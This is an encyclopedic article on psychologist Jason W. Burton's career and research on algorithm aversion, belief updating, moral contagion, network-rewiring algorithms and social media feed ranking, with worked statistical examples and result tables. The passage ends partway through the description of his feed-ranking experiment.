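# Jason W. Burton: career and research on algorithms, belief and collective judgement

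## Education, posts and collaborators, 2012 to 2026

Jason W. Burton is a psychologist and computational social scientist who studies how digital technologies, including social media feeds and large language models (LLMs), affect what people believe and how well groups make judgements. He is a tenure-track assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen, in a joint post between the Department of Psychology and the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science (SODAS). He is also an associate research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin.

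Burton's doctorate is in psychology, but on his University of Copenhagen profile he calls himself a computational social scientist, someone who studies social behaviour with computational methods. According to SODAS's staff list, *People*, he works with online experiments, computational models and digital trace data, the records people leave when they use online services. He uses them to understand existing systems and to design alternatives. Much of this work concerns collective intelligence, the ability of a group to judge, decide or solve problems better than its members could alone.

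### Education and first research posts

Burton took a BA in psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 2012 to 2016. He then took an MSc in organizational psychiatry and psychology at King's College London, which the CV on his Max Planck Institute for Human Development page dates to 2016–17. According to his author biography at The Conversation, he also held a research position in Copenhagen Business School's Department of Digitalization before starting his doctorate. He later returned to the department as a faculty member.

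From 2018 to 2022 he was a doctoral student at Birkbeck, University of London, where he belonged to the Centre for Cognition, Computation & Modelling. His supervisor was Ulrike Hahn, a cognitive psychologist who works on reasoning and argument. During these years he also worked with HATCH Analytics as a research psychologist, applying behavioural findings in the workplace, according to his profile at The Decision Lab, a behavioural science publisher and consultancy. He wrote an essay for The Decision Lab on what he called the post-truth problem, guided by a Victorian essay.

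Burton continued to pursue that concern in his thesis, *Understanding and Supporting Belief Accuracy in a Digital World* (Burton, 2022), which he submitted in March 2022. He examined two common explanations of why people hold inaccurate beliefs and then tested an algorithmic remedy.

### Copenhagen Business School and Berlin

Burton became an assistant professor at Copenhagen Business School in 2022. His profile there lists applied machine learning, big data analytics and big data management among his subjects, although his three degrees are in psychology. He co-led the department's Computational Social Science Lab, which studies systems in which people and technology interact and builds digital tools for business and society.

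Burton's link with Berlin began a year later, when he won a place in the 2022 round of the Humboldt Research Fellowship Programme for Postdocs, which brings foreign researchers to German institutions. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation lists 1 January 2023 as the start of its sponsorship and Ralph Hertwig as his host. Hertwig heads the Max Planck Institute's Center for Adaptive Rationality, which studies how people make decisions with limited time and information. After the six-month fellowship, Burton remained there as an associate research scientist alongside his job in Denmark.

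Most of his work at the business school concerned groups rather than individuals. The Computational Social Science Lab's news items for 2024 include three of his papers, on networks, on LLMs and on public attitudes to experiments on social media. That July he gave two talks at the International Conference on Computational Social Science at the University of Pennsylvania. One was about ranking algorithms for social media. The other compared two models of social influence, one in which people average their opinions and one in which they exchange arguments. In September he spoke on LLMs and collective intelligence at a European Association for Decision Making summer school, held at the Max Planck Institute.

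He has also tried to bring this research to policymakers. On 4 August 2025 he ran a half-day workshop, *Collective Intelligence × Tech Policy*, at ACM Collective Intelligence in San Diego with Joseph Bak-Coleman of the Santa Fe Institute, Naomi Shiffman of the Atlantic Council and Luke Thorburn of King's College London. Their premise was that technology policy often assumes simple, top-down effects, whereas the problems it addresses arise from many people reacting to one another. Participants worked in groups on recommendations for AI safety, content moderation and interoperability (the ability of users and data to move between competing services).

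### The move to the University of Copenhagen

Burton changed employers in 2025, most likely in the second half of the year. The preprint record for *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025), dated 13 June 2025, lists his affiliations as the business school and the Max Planck Institute. The August workshop page also lists him at the business school, with an email address there, although the organizers may have written the page weeks earlier. A November 2025 copy of his profile lists him at the University of Copenhagen. Neither the profile nor the SODAS staff list gives a start date.

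The University of Copenhagen advertised a post that fits this window. In *Tenure-track Assistant Professorship or Associate Professorship in Psychology and Social Data Science*, the Department of Psychology and SODAS invited applications by 31 March 2025 for a joint post available from 1 August, with roughly 80 percent of it in psychology. This does not establish when Burton started, because the advertisement allowed for an earlier or later start and does not name the person hired. SODAS also lists Kelton Minor and Lau Lilleholt in joint posts with psychology, so Burton may not have filled this vacancy.

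According to the advertisement, a tenure-track assistant professorship at the University of Copenhagen is a six-year contract. At least six months before it ends, a committee assesses whether the holder can be considered for promotion to a permanent associate professorship. If Burton's contract began in the second half of 2025 and runs its normal course, his assessment is due by around the first half of 2031.

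Burton was in his new post by 2026. The contact details in the University of Copenhagen press release *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* give his title as "Tenure Track Assistant Professor" ("SoMe" is a Danish abbreviation for social media). The Humboldt Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published an essay of his in 2023, still list him at the business school, and his Max Planck CV stops at the fellowship.

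### Collaborators

Hahn is his longest-standing collaborator, and all three empirical chapters of the thesis are joint work with her and others. Adam J. L. Harris and Punit Shah worked with them on belief updating, the change in a person's stated belief after seeing new information. Nicole Cruz joined them for a study of moral contagion, the idea that posts with moral and emotional wording spread further online. Abdullah Almaatouq and M. Amin Rahimian worked with them on the last chapter, about rewiring algorithms, which change who sees whose judgement in a network. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, funded the project that led to that chapter, and the four published a version of the work in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2024.

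Burton has written with Mari-Klara Stein and Tina Blegind Jensen about algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than human judgement. This work is the least connected to his other research because it deals with one person and one piece of advice.

The Berlin group centres on Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen. Together they ran the experiment on social media feeds described in the 2026 press release and in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). Lorenz-Spreen has since taken a post at Dresden University of Technology. Hertwig's documented role is as host during the fellowship.

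Vincent Straub works with Burton on the ethics of experiments researchers run on social media platforms. Straub is first author on their joint publications from 2024 and 2025, two of which also involved Lorenz-Spreen and M. Geers.

Some of these collaborators have also worked together. Burton led a group of 28 researchers, including Hahn, Almaatouq and Herzog, in writing a 2024 paper on LLMs and collective intelligence.

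### Awards and memberships

The feed experiment received an honorable mention for best paper at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. Burton is a member of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of scientists that assesses research on threats to the information people rely on. According to his IPIE entry, he has also won awards at two academic conferences, ACM Collective Intelligence and the International Conference on Computational Social Science. Nesta, the Humboldt Foundation and the Knight Institute have sponsored his work. He has been an affiliate of Denmark's Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence since 2023.

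### Collective intelligence and the wisdom of the crowd

Researchers often use "collective intelligence" and "wisdom of the crowd" interchangeably, but the second term is narrower. It refers to the tendency of an average or vote over many judgements to be more accurate than most of the individual judgements. The review *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether people interact. A wise crowd can consist of people who never meet and whose answers are collected once and combined, while collective intelligence describes groups whose members work together, share what they know and adapt. It also seems to depend on more than individual ability, since the review cites evidence that a group's general ability across tasks does not correlate strongly with the average or highest intelligence among its members.

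Participants in Burton's experiments influence one another, as in a collaborating group, but he measures the accuracy of their combined judgement, as one would for a crowd.

Collective error is the squared distance between a group's average judgement and the truth. For example, three people estimate the probability of an event at 60, 80 and 100 percent. The event happens, so the best possible answer was 100. Their errors are 40, 20 and 0 points, which square to 1,600, 400 and 0, an average of 666.7. The group's average forecast is 80, which is 20 points off, so its collective error is 400. The group does better than its average member but worse than its best one, who was exactly right.

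The difference between 666.7 and 400 is 266.7, and this is the variance of the three forecasts, the average squared distance of each from the group's mean of 80. It is no coincidence. In his thesis Burton relies on a result known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, which he takes from the work of Scott Page:

collective error = average individual squared error − variance of the judgements

In the proof, each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between their forecast and the group's mean and the other between that mean and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the collective error.

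So diversity matters as well as individual accuracy. A change in the forecasts usually changes both terms of the formula at once, so the formula does not imply that a group should simply seek out more disagreement. The table shows the original group and three variations.

| Forecasts (percent) | Average individual squared error | Variance | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | 666.7 | 266.7 | 400 |
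| 70, 80, 90 | 466.7 | 66.7 | 400 |
| 80, 90, 100 | 166.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 70, 75, 80 | 641.7 | 16.7 | 625 |

Forecasts of 70, 80 and 90 are much less diverse than the original three, but the collective error is the same because the mean has not changed. The last two rows are closer to what happens when people talk. If the original three forecasters talk and end up at 80, 90 and 100, they lose diversity but gain more in individual accuracy, so collective error falls to 100. If they end up at 70, 75 and 80 instead, the average member is still slightly more accurate than before, but collective error rises to 625. Early theorists of crowd wisdom avoided this complication by assuming that people judge independently. People rarely do so online, and Burton argued that whether contact helps a group then depends on whether its members gain more in accuracy than they lose in diversity.

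## Algorithmic advice and the accuracy of beliefs, 2017 to 2023

Burton's early research was about individuals. He first studied algorithm aversion and then, in his thesis, examined two explanations of inaccurate beliefs. In each case he came to doubt how researchers measured the problem.

### Reliance on algorithmic advice

Psychologists have known for decades that statistical formulas and other mechanical aids can improve human decisions, but people do not always use them. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the idea of algorithm aversion, reporting that people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

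In *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020), Burton, Stein and Jensen reviewed 61 peer-reviewed articles published between 1950 and 2018. They sorted the proposed causes and solutions into five themes: users' expectations and expertise, their autonomy in the decision, their incentives, the algorithm's compatibility with how they think, and differing ideas of what makes a decision rational. The themes overlap in practice. Burton and his colleagues concluded that the field needed to integrate its theories.

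The remedy for algorithm aversion depends on its cause. If people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake, they may need to learn how often it errs compared with a human. If they dislike losing control of the decision, designers can give them some control back. Dietvorst and his co-authors reported in 2016 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This may reduce accuracy, since users can make a good forecast worse.

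Burton had already proposed a remedy for the clash between ideas of rationality in a 2018 essay for The Decision Lab, *Algorithms for Simpler Decision-Making (2/2)*. Standard algorithms look for the option with the best expected outcome, which makes sense when the probabilities and consequences are known. People usually decide without that information and with little time, so they rely on rules of thumb. They form their own judgement before accepting or rejecting an algorithm's answer, and Burton thought they usually followed their intuition. He suggested building algorithms that work more like human rules of thumb, using a few pieces of information in a set order, so that a person and an algorithm could go through the evidence together and reach one conclusion. He did not test this proposal in the essay.

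Burton, Stein and Jensen (2023), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion in Human-Machine Decision-Making*, kept the five themes but paid more attention to methods and measurement. Many experiments use some version of a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a forecaster's first estimate is 40, the algorithm's is 60 and the forecaster settles on 55. The weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Following the advice cuts the forecaster's error from 20 to 5 if the true value is 60, but raises it from 0 to 15 if the true value is 40. The weight of advice is the same in both cases. Experimenters often make sure that the algorithm's advice is highly accurate, so a higher weight means a better decision. Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that accuracy, and a high weight may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency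 to rely too much on a machine.

More recent research supports this shift. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found evidence that people can both underuse helpful AI and rely too much on AI that performs badly. They may underuse it because they cannot see how it works, want to keep their autonomy or distrust the institution behind it. The 2020 review already included autonomy among its themes, but it started from algorithm aversion, which covers only the first of these errors.

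Explaining how an algorithm works does not always reduce people's aversion to it. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion group, with employees who decide how many items to send to each store. They were less averse to recommendations from a machine learning model they could not interpret than to those from an algorithm they could. The experiment covered one company and one kind of decision, so it does not show that people generally trust opaque systems more.

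### Bounded rationality and the thesis

Burton's 2018 essay drew on Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who developed the theory of bounded rationality. In this theory, people make decisions with limited mental capacity and information, so their behaviour depends on both the mind and the environment. Simon compared the two to the blades of a pair of scissors, and Burton organized his thesis around this idea.

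Burton argued that research on inaccurate beliefs had treated the mind and the environment separately. Many psychologists blamed the mind, holding that people believe what they want to believe. Researchers who studied digital media tended to blame the environment, including bots, ranking algorithms and the competition for attention. Burton tested one prominent claim from each side, then examined rewiring algorithms in his third study.

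Burton was cautious about the assumption that the internet had made beliefs less accurate. He cited work by Uscinski and Parent, who examined more than 100,000 letters to the *New York Times* and *Chicago Tribune* from 1890 to 2010 and found no substantial increase in conspiratorial content.

He also counted a habit of mind as a bias only if it made people systematically less accurate. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason asked people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 by proposing sequences of their own. Some mainly tried sequences that fitted their guess, and the experiment became a standard example of confirmation bias. That strategy may have been inefficient, but 21 of the 29 participants still identified the rule, which was that the numbers increase.

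### Good news, bad news and neutral events

Burton tested the psychological claim that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported this in 2011, and many later studies used their procedure, known as the update method. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing an event, see how common it is in the general population (the base rate) and then estimate their own chance again. Most studies used unpleasant events, for which a base rate lower than the participant's first estimate counts as good news and a higher one counts as bad news.

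The update method can misclassify news because people know things about themselves that affect their own risk. In Burton's example, Sam puts their own chance of divorce at 5 percent because they do not plan to marry, and believes that 50 percent of people divorce. The true figure is 45 percent. Researchers using the update method would call this bad news because 45 is more than 5. But Sam has learned that divorce is less common than Sam thought, so their estimate of their own chance should fall slightly.

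Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the change. It uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

personal odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio stands for what people know about themselves. Sam estimates their personal odds at 5 to 95, or 0.053, and the base-rate odds at 1, so the ratio is 0.053. Multiplying this ratio by the true base-rate odds of 45 to 55, or 0.818, gives personal odds of 0.043, a probability of about 4.1 percent.

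Even if good and bad news are sorted correctly, rational updating can look biased because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. Someone who thinks an unpleasant event happens to 50 percent of people and has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 should put their own risk at 71.4 percent. If they learn that the true base rate is 65 percent, they should raise that estimate by 10.9 points. If they learn that it is 35 percent, they should lower it by 14 points. Their error about the base rate was 15 points in both cases, but the larger change after good news makes them look optimistic. With a likelihood ratio of 0.4, the pattern reverses and they look pessimistic.

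Punit Shah and colleagues had made this criticism in 2016. In a paper published in *Cognition* in 2022, Shah, Burton and their co-authors tested it with events that people do not care about. They ran three studies, each with 100 participants in the United Kingdom and the same 51 events. The questions included whether the next shop a participant visited would have air conditioning (30 percent) and whether they would use more than 3.7 gigabytes of mobile data in the next four weeks (17 percent). Participants rated how they would feel about each event, and the main analysis included only the events that each participant rated as neither positive nor negative.

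The studies differed only in the order of the tasks. The table shows how many percentage points participants moved towards the base rate after neutral events.

| | Neutral responses | Base rate below first estimate | Base rate above first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1,521 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Study 2 | 1,699 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Study 3 | 1,667 | 10.6 | 4.1 |

In all three studies, participants revised their estimates much further downwards than upwards for neutral events, such as the next shop having air conditioning. Researchers would have read this pattern as optimism if the events had been unpleasant, but optimism cannot explain it when people have no reason to hope an event won't happen. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that people favour good news. Across the three studies combined, the gap was 7.1 points for neutral events and 8.5 points for unpleasant ones.

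Burton and his co-authors then tried several corrections. Classifying each response by what the participant had believed about the base rate changed the category of about a quarter of the responses and reduced the gap for neutral events by 63 to 78 percent. Other corrections gave inconsistent results. Three of them, including the regression from the 2011 paper, showed a gap in Study 1 but not in Studies 2 and 3. A fourth study, with 200 participants and 20 of the events, reproduced the main result but was inconclusive on most of the corrections.

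Neil Garrett and Sharot had defended optimistic updating against the earlier criticism in 2017, before these experiments. They included pleasant events, for which a higher base rate is good news. Their participants revised more upwards for pleasant events and more downwards for unpleasant ones, as the optimism account predicts. This result counts against the claim that the method always favours downward revisions. Burton replied that the artefact depends on the base rates and on what people know about themselves, so a different set of events can reverse it.

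Burton's own data are inconclusive. Participants' feelings about an event affected the size of the gap, and there was no significant gap for pleasant events across the three studies. In Study 3 the gap reversed for pleasant events, as Garrett and Sharot would expect, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers reclassified the responses. The researchers had also chosen the events to be neutral, so the study was a weaker test of pleasant and unpleasant ones.

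In 2017, Bojana Kuzmanovic and Lionel Rigoux built a model that adjusts for people's knowledge about themselves. Burton objected that their measure of this knowledge changes with the estimated base rate even when the likelihood ratio stays the same. When he applied the model to neutral events, it too showed a gap in Study 1 and in the combined data.

The dispute was still open when Burton submitted his thesis. He had given good reasons not to rely on the update method, but he accepted that optimistic updating might exist alongside the artefact. He cited seven studies in which economists had tested for it using lotteries where the true probabilities are known. Two found optimistic updating and five did not.

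### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

Burton's second study examined a claim about what makes messages spread online. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame" and "disgust", and found that each one was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. They called this moral contagion. If the effect is real and general, messages expressing outrage may spread further on social media regardless of how informative they are.

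*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) reproduced the moral contagion result with the original data, then applied the same word lists and type of statistical model to six other sets of tweets. It reported the results as incidence rate ratios, where 1.10 means 10 percent more sharing for each additional listed word and 0.90 means 10 percent less.

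They also tested a deliberately absurd alternative, "XYZ contagion", by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet instead of moral-emotional words. Nobody had a theory that these letters make people share messages, so a positive result would show how easily large datasets produce meaningless correlations.

| Topic | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
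| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six datasets, and the absurd letter count did so in four. The letter count also fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words alone in five of the six. When the researchers added the controls from the 2017 study, such as the number of followers, the effect disappeared in the COVID-19 tweets but remained in the Mueller report tweets.

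The #MeToo result is the most serious of the failures, because that dataset was large and sharing fell by 9 percent with each moral-emotional word. The Brexit and Women's March datasets were small, and their margins of error are wide enough to include a 12 percent increase. The election dataset contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show what helps an ordinary tweet become popular.

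Tweet length may also explain why the letters predicted sharing. Longer tweets contain more letters, and length may be related to sharing for other reasons. This would not vindicate the original finding, since longer tweets also have room for more moral words. The researchers could not test the letters on the 2017 tweets because the raw data lacked the necessary retweet counts.

Researchers must decide which differences between tweets, such as length, to account for, and what to do with a few enormously popular tweets that can determine the result for hundreds of thousands of others. Burton and his co-authors showed how much these choices matter by using specification curve analysis, in which researchers run every version of an analysis they consider defensible and compare all the results instead of reporting only one.

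They ran different versions of the analysis on the three largest datasets, varying whether they counted moral-emotional words or letters, which controls they included and whether they left out the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. There were 80 possible versions for the COVID-19 and Mueller report tweets and 56 for #MeToo, where some information was missing. Depending on the version and the dataset, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing, less sharing or no clear difference.

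The median results supported moral contagion more than this range suggests, with about 20 percent more sharing per word for COVID-19, 11 percent more for the Mueller report and 2 percent less for #MeToo. The median increases for the letters were smaller, at roughly 4 to 7 percent, but they appeared in all three datasets. Burton and colleagues did not believe that the letters influence anyone. They concluded that researchers should not rely on this kind of correlation without experiments or other methods for establishing causes.

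In the thesis, Burton also tested the word lists against human judgements of whether tweets expressed moral views. On a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect, the lists scored 83 percent for tweets about #MeToo but only 52 percent for a set containing hate speech. Some of the differences between topics could therefore come from poor measurement.

By April 2021, Brady and Jay Van Bavel had combined 27 studies from five laboratories in a preprint (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*). They had also repeated the original analysis on newer topics, including the death of George Floyd and the controversy over masks.

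*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) is the published version. In a new replication with 849,266 observations and a plan fixed in advance, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 percent more sharing. Across all the available studies, with 4.8 million observations, the figure was 12 percent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 percent. The effect also appeared when they used the language model GPT-3.5 to measure moral-emotional content, which partly answers the worry about word lists.

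This is strong evidence that the correlation is real on average, although smaller than the original 20 percent. It weakens the suggestion in Burton's paper that the 2017 result might be a coincidence. It does not establish that the words themselves cause the sharing, because tweets containing them could differ from other tweets in the same other ways in every dataset. Burton acknowledged that laboratory work by Brady and others seemed to support a causal effect, but he objected to inferring one from tweets alone, and that objection applies however many tweets are analysed.

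The effect also varies by topic, which the average does not show. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue in terms of individuals. The effect weakened or reversed for structural questions of governance. In debates about gender-based violence, fear drove sharing and moral-emotional wording could reduce it, much as it seemed to in the #MeToo tweets Burton studied.

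## Redesigning networks and feeds for better group judgement, 2021 to 2026

In the third study of his doctorate, Burton turned from explaining inaccurate beliefs to preventing them. He and his co-authors designed algorithms that rewire a group's network and are meant to make its forecasts more accurate, even when nobody knows the right answer. He later applied the same idea to social media feeds.

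### Rewiring algorithms

*Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks* (Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) describes three rules for groups of 16. Each member estimates the probability of an event, sees a few others' estimates and revises their own. Between rounds, the algorithm changes who sees whom.

If the group's average forecast is above 50 percent, the mean-extreme rule shows the highest forecast to the three members with the lowest. If the average is below 50 percent, it shows the lowest forecast to the three members with the highest. This pulls outliers towards the majority's side, which reduces the group's diversity but is meant to make individual forecasts more accurate.

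The polarize rule protects diversity instead. The algorithm stops showing other people's forecasts to the members with the highest and lowest forecasts, so that they aren't influenced by the rest of the group. It then shows the lowest forecast to the members ranked seventh and eighth from the bottom, and the highest to those ranked ninth and tenth, which exposes the middle of the group to both extremes.

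The third rule, scheduling, does not use the forecasts. It pairs people so that nobody meets the same partner twice. Four rounds are enough for information from all 16 members to reach everyone, because each round can double the number of people whose information a member has, from one to two, four, eight and 16.

Burton and his co-authors first tried the rules on simulated people. Each one started at 50 percent, received some evidence of varying quality and updated by Bayes' theorem. Over the next four rounds they revised their forecasts like this:

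new forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × average of the forecasts they see

The weight w that people gave their own estimate was about 0.75, so someone at 80 percent who saw an average of 40 percent would move to 70 percent. The weight was slightly higher for people closer to the truth, but Burton and colleagues found the same pattern, a little weaker, when they removed or reversed that difference.

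They ran 500 simulations in each of nine settings and compared every rule with a network whose connections stayed fixed. In the one setting with good evidence, the rules made little difference because people were already nearly right. In the other eight, mean-extreme and scheduling lowered collective error and polarize raised it. The simulated people were unbiased, so the average already leaned towards the truth, and showing the middle of the group a badly wrong forecast could only do harm. When the researchers started everyone at 10 percent belief in something true, so the majority was wrong, mean-extreme often made the group worse and polarize helped more often, though only slightly.

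### The forecasting experiment

For the experiment in his thesis, Burton recruited 704 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They formed 44 networks of 16, with 11 for each rule and 11 with fixed connections. Each network forecast ten events due in early February 2021, such as whether the United States would rejoin the Paris climate agreement and whether both Super Bowl teams would score more than 20 points. Participants first gave a probability and a short reason on their own, then saw others' answers and revised their own in each of four rounds. The base payment was $7.25, and members of the three most accurate networks earned double.

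The main test, which the researchers had registered in advance, compared the networks' collective error after the last round. The four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.503), meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

Burton then ran a test he had not preregistered, comparing each network's final error with its own error before anyone communicated, because the networks had started from different forecasts. He had planned to make the conditions comparable by reshuffling 64 people between rounds, but the software could not handle this. The second test did show a difference between conditions (p = 0.044). Polarize networks improved, scheduled networks stayed about the same, and mean-extreme and fixed networks got worse. But the difference was no longer significant when Burton measured error without squaring it, so the result is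 weak evidence for the polarize rule.

The University of Pittsburgh (2021), where Rahimian works, reported that the polarize groups improved on their first forecasts but were no more accurate overall than the control group. In a 2023 essay, Burton mentioned only the improvement.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had wanted 1,280 participants but spent much of their budget on pilot tests. On six of the ten events, none of the 44 networks ended up on the right side of 50 percent, by Burton's count. He suggested that participants knew too little for any algorithm to have useful information to spread. None of the six events happened, so every network must have ended up rating each of them at 50 percent or more. This is hard to reconcile with his report that the networks were well calibrated before communicating, which would mean that their estimates roughly matched how often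 events happened.

The effect on diversity was clearer. Final forecasts varied more within polarize networks than in any other condition. Collective forecasts from polarize networks were also the least likely to become more extreme, with 65 percent doing so compared with 77 percent from fixed networks.

### When social influence helps

Polarize had looked harmful in the first simulations but helpful in the experiment. Burton's explanation was that the best rule depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. He had worked on this with Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues. Their paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people completed 54 numerical estimation tasks.

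They compared groups in which everyone has equal influence with groups in which one person has more. In their model, the group's estimate is:

group estimate = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all estimates

Here ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides. Anyone is equally likely to be the central person.

Suppose the true value is 100 and five people estimate 60, 80, 100, 120 and 900. Their average is 252. If ω is one third and the central person said 80, the group's estimate falls to about 195. It also improves if the central person said 60, 100 or 120, and gets worse only if they said 900. Concentrating influence in a randomly chosen person therefore helps four times out of five, because it usually reduces the weight on the estimate of 900. If the estimates are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, the average is already 100, so giving one person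 extra weight either leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

The experimental data fitted this account. Centralized influence went with lower error when a few people gave very high estimates, while equal influence did better when the estimates were closer to a symmetrical bell curve. A wide spread of estimates can matter too, but the simple average is unreliable because of the long tail of high estimates. Almaatouq and colleagues could measure the shape of a distribution without knowing the true answer, but they needed people's first estimates. They noted that similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions, so an organization could use past data to decide how to structure a group.

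Burton then simulated his rewiring rules with first estimates from the same 54 tasks. Mean-extreme gave the lowest error on 31 tasks, mostly those with long tails. Polarize was best on 15, mostly the more symmetrical ones, and scheduling was best on eight. Fixed networks were never the best, but the four conditions were almost equally accurate when averaged over all the tasks. The benefit therefore depends on choosing the right rule for each task, and Burton has not tested with real groups whether anyone can do that in advance.

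### Engagement and intelligence metrics

Social media users rarely report their beliefs as numbers, so a platform could not apply these rules directly. In his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Burton considered what a platform could use instead.

Burton began by explaining why platforms rank posts by engagement. There is far more content online than anyone can read, so something has to select what people see. Platforms want to keep their users and earn money, but they cannot easily calculate how much each post contributes to those goals, so they count likes, replies and viewing time instead. Burton accepted that people usually get some value from what they engage with. But he objected that posts compete for limited attention, and studies suggest that negative, divisive and false posts often get more of it. He acknowledged that there was no decisive evidence on whether engagement-based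 ranking makes people's beliefs less accurate.

Burton drew on research that treats this as an alignment problem. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what people want or value. Aligning a recommender system, an algorithm that chooses what users see, means choosing a human value, finding a way to measure it and adjusting the algorithm to promote it. One of his examples was Spotify, whose researchers added a measure of fairness so that recommendations would not keep favouring already popular artists.

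To promote collective accuracy, Burton proposed "intelligence metrics", which estimate whether a post is likely to change a particular user's belief in a way that makes the group more accurate. Platforms cannot simply promote true posts, because nobody yet knows the truth about a future event, and platforms seldom have a record of who has been right before. A metric could use people's stated beliefs, the wording of posts, the structure of the network or patterns of engagement. For instance, if one political group upvotes a post and the other ignores it, the algorithm could show it to the second group, in case they are missing something.

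A pilot with 49 people illustrated what this would select. The post with the most engagement called Joe Biden senile. The algorithm would show liberals a different post, one of the highest-scoring on the intelligence metric, which pointed out that Biden's approval rating had fallen steadily since he took office.

This metric relies on the assumption that what one side likes and the other overlooks is often informative. It does not measure accuracy, and such content could just as well be partisan or wrong.

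In the essay, Burton addressed the objection that ordinary people cannot deliberate well. He replied that many famous demonstrations of irrationality come from artificial tasks, and that groups can reason well even when their members do not. He agreed that deliberation has value beyond accuracy and that collective intelligence includes abilities such as creativity, but he thought accuracy was easier to measure. He also accepted that optimizing for accuracy might sometimes exclude people from a discussion.

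Burton argued that every feed needs an algorithm, in response to critics who consider all algorithmic curation manipulative. Even showing the newest posts first is a rule, and he thought it a poor one because it rewards people who post constantly. He preferred that platforms publish how their algorithms work, involve users in designing them or let users choose their own.

His reply to the commercial objection was less convincing. He argued that companies can profit from doing good, as the popularity of fair trade coffee shows, and that nobody had shown that users would like intelligence-based ranking less. But fair trade doesn't change the coffee itself, whereas a feed that challenges its users may be less enjoyable. Burton's next experiment gave some evidence on this.

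### The feed experiment

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen compared five ways of choosing posts, and published the results in a short conference paper in 2024 and a longer version at CHI 2026. In the 2026 abstract, they describe the same two-wave design and draw the same conclusions, including which ranking did worst. They give the number of participants as 1,500, which was their recruitment target. The figures below are from the 2024 paper, in which they report 1,492 participants after exclusions.

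In the first wave, 497 people in the United States upvoted, downvoted or passed on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Half the posts on each topic argued for a claim and half against it. Three topics were forecasts: whether the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of July 2023 than six months earlier, whether that July would be the hottest on record, and whether Biden's approval rating would be above 44 percent. Only the forecast of a record-hot July came true. The other three topics were matters of opinion, on content moderation, gender-neutral bathrooms and religion.

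People upvoted 57 percent of the posts that agreed with their existing belief and 24 percent of those that did not. Toxic posts, meaning those a Google classifier predicted readers would find offensive, received more upvotes and downvotes combined.

In the second wave, 995 new participants stated their beliefs on each topic, saw three posts about it and stated their beliefs again. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of these rankings:

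| Ranking | The three posts shown on each topic |
|---|---|
| Random | Chosen by chance for each participant |
| Engagement-based | Most upvotes and downvotes in total |
| Personalized engagement-based | Most upvotes from the participant's own political side |
| Bridging-based | Most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the participant's own |

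Bridging-based ranking is meant to promote posts that opposed groups both approve of. Aviv Ovadya proposed it and developed it with Luke Thorburn, who later ran the 2025 technology policy workshop with Burton. The version in the experiment measured only how evenly approval was split between the two sides, so a post with five upvotes from each side would rank as high as one with a hundred from each.

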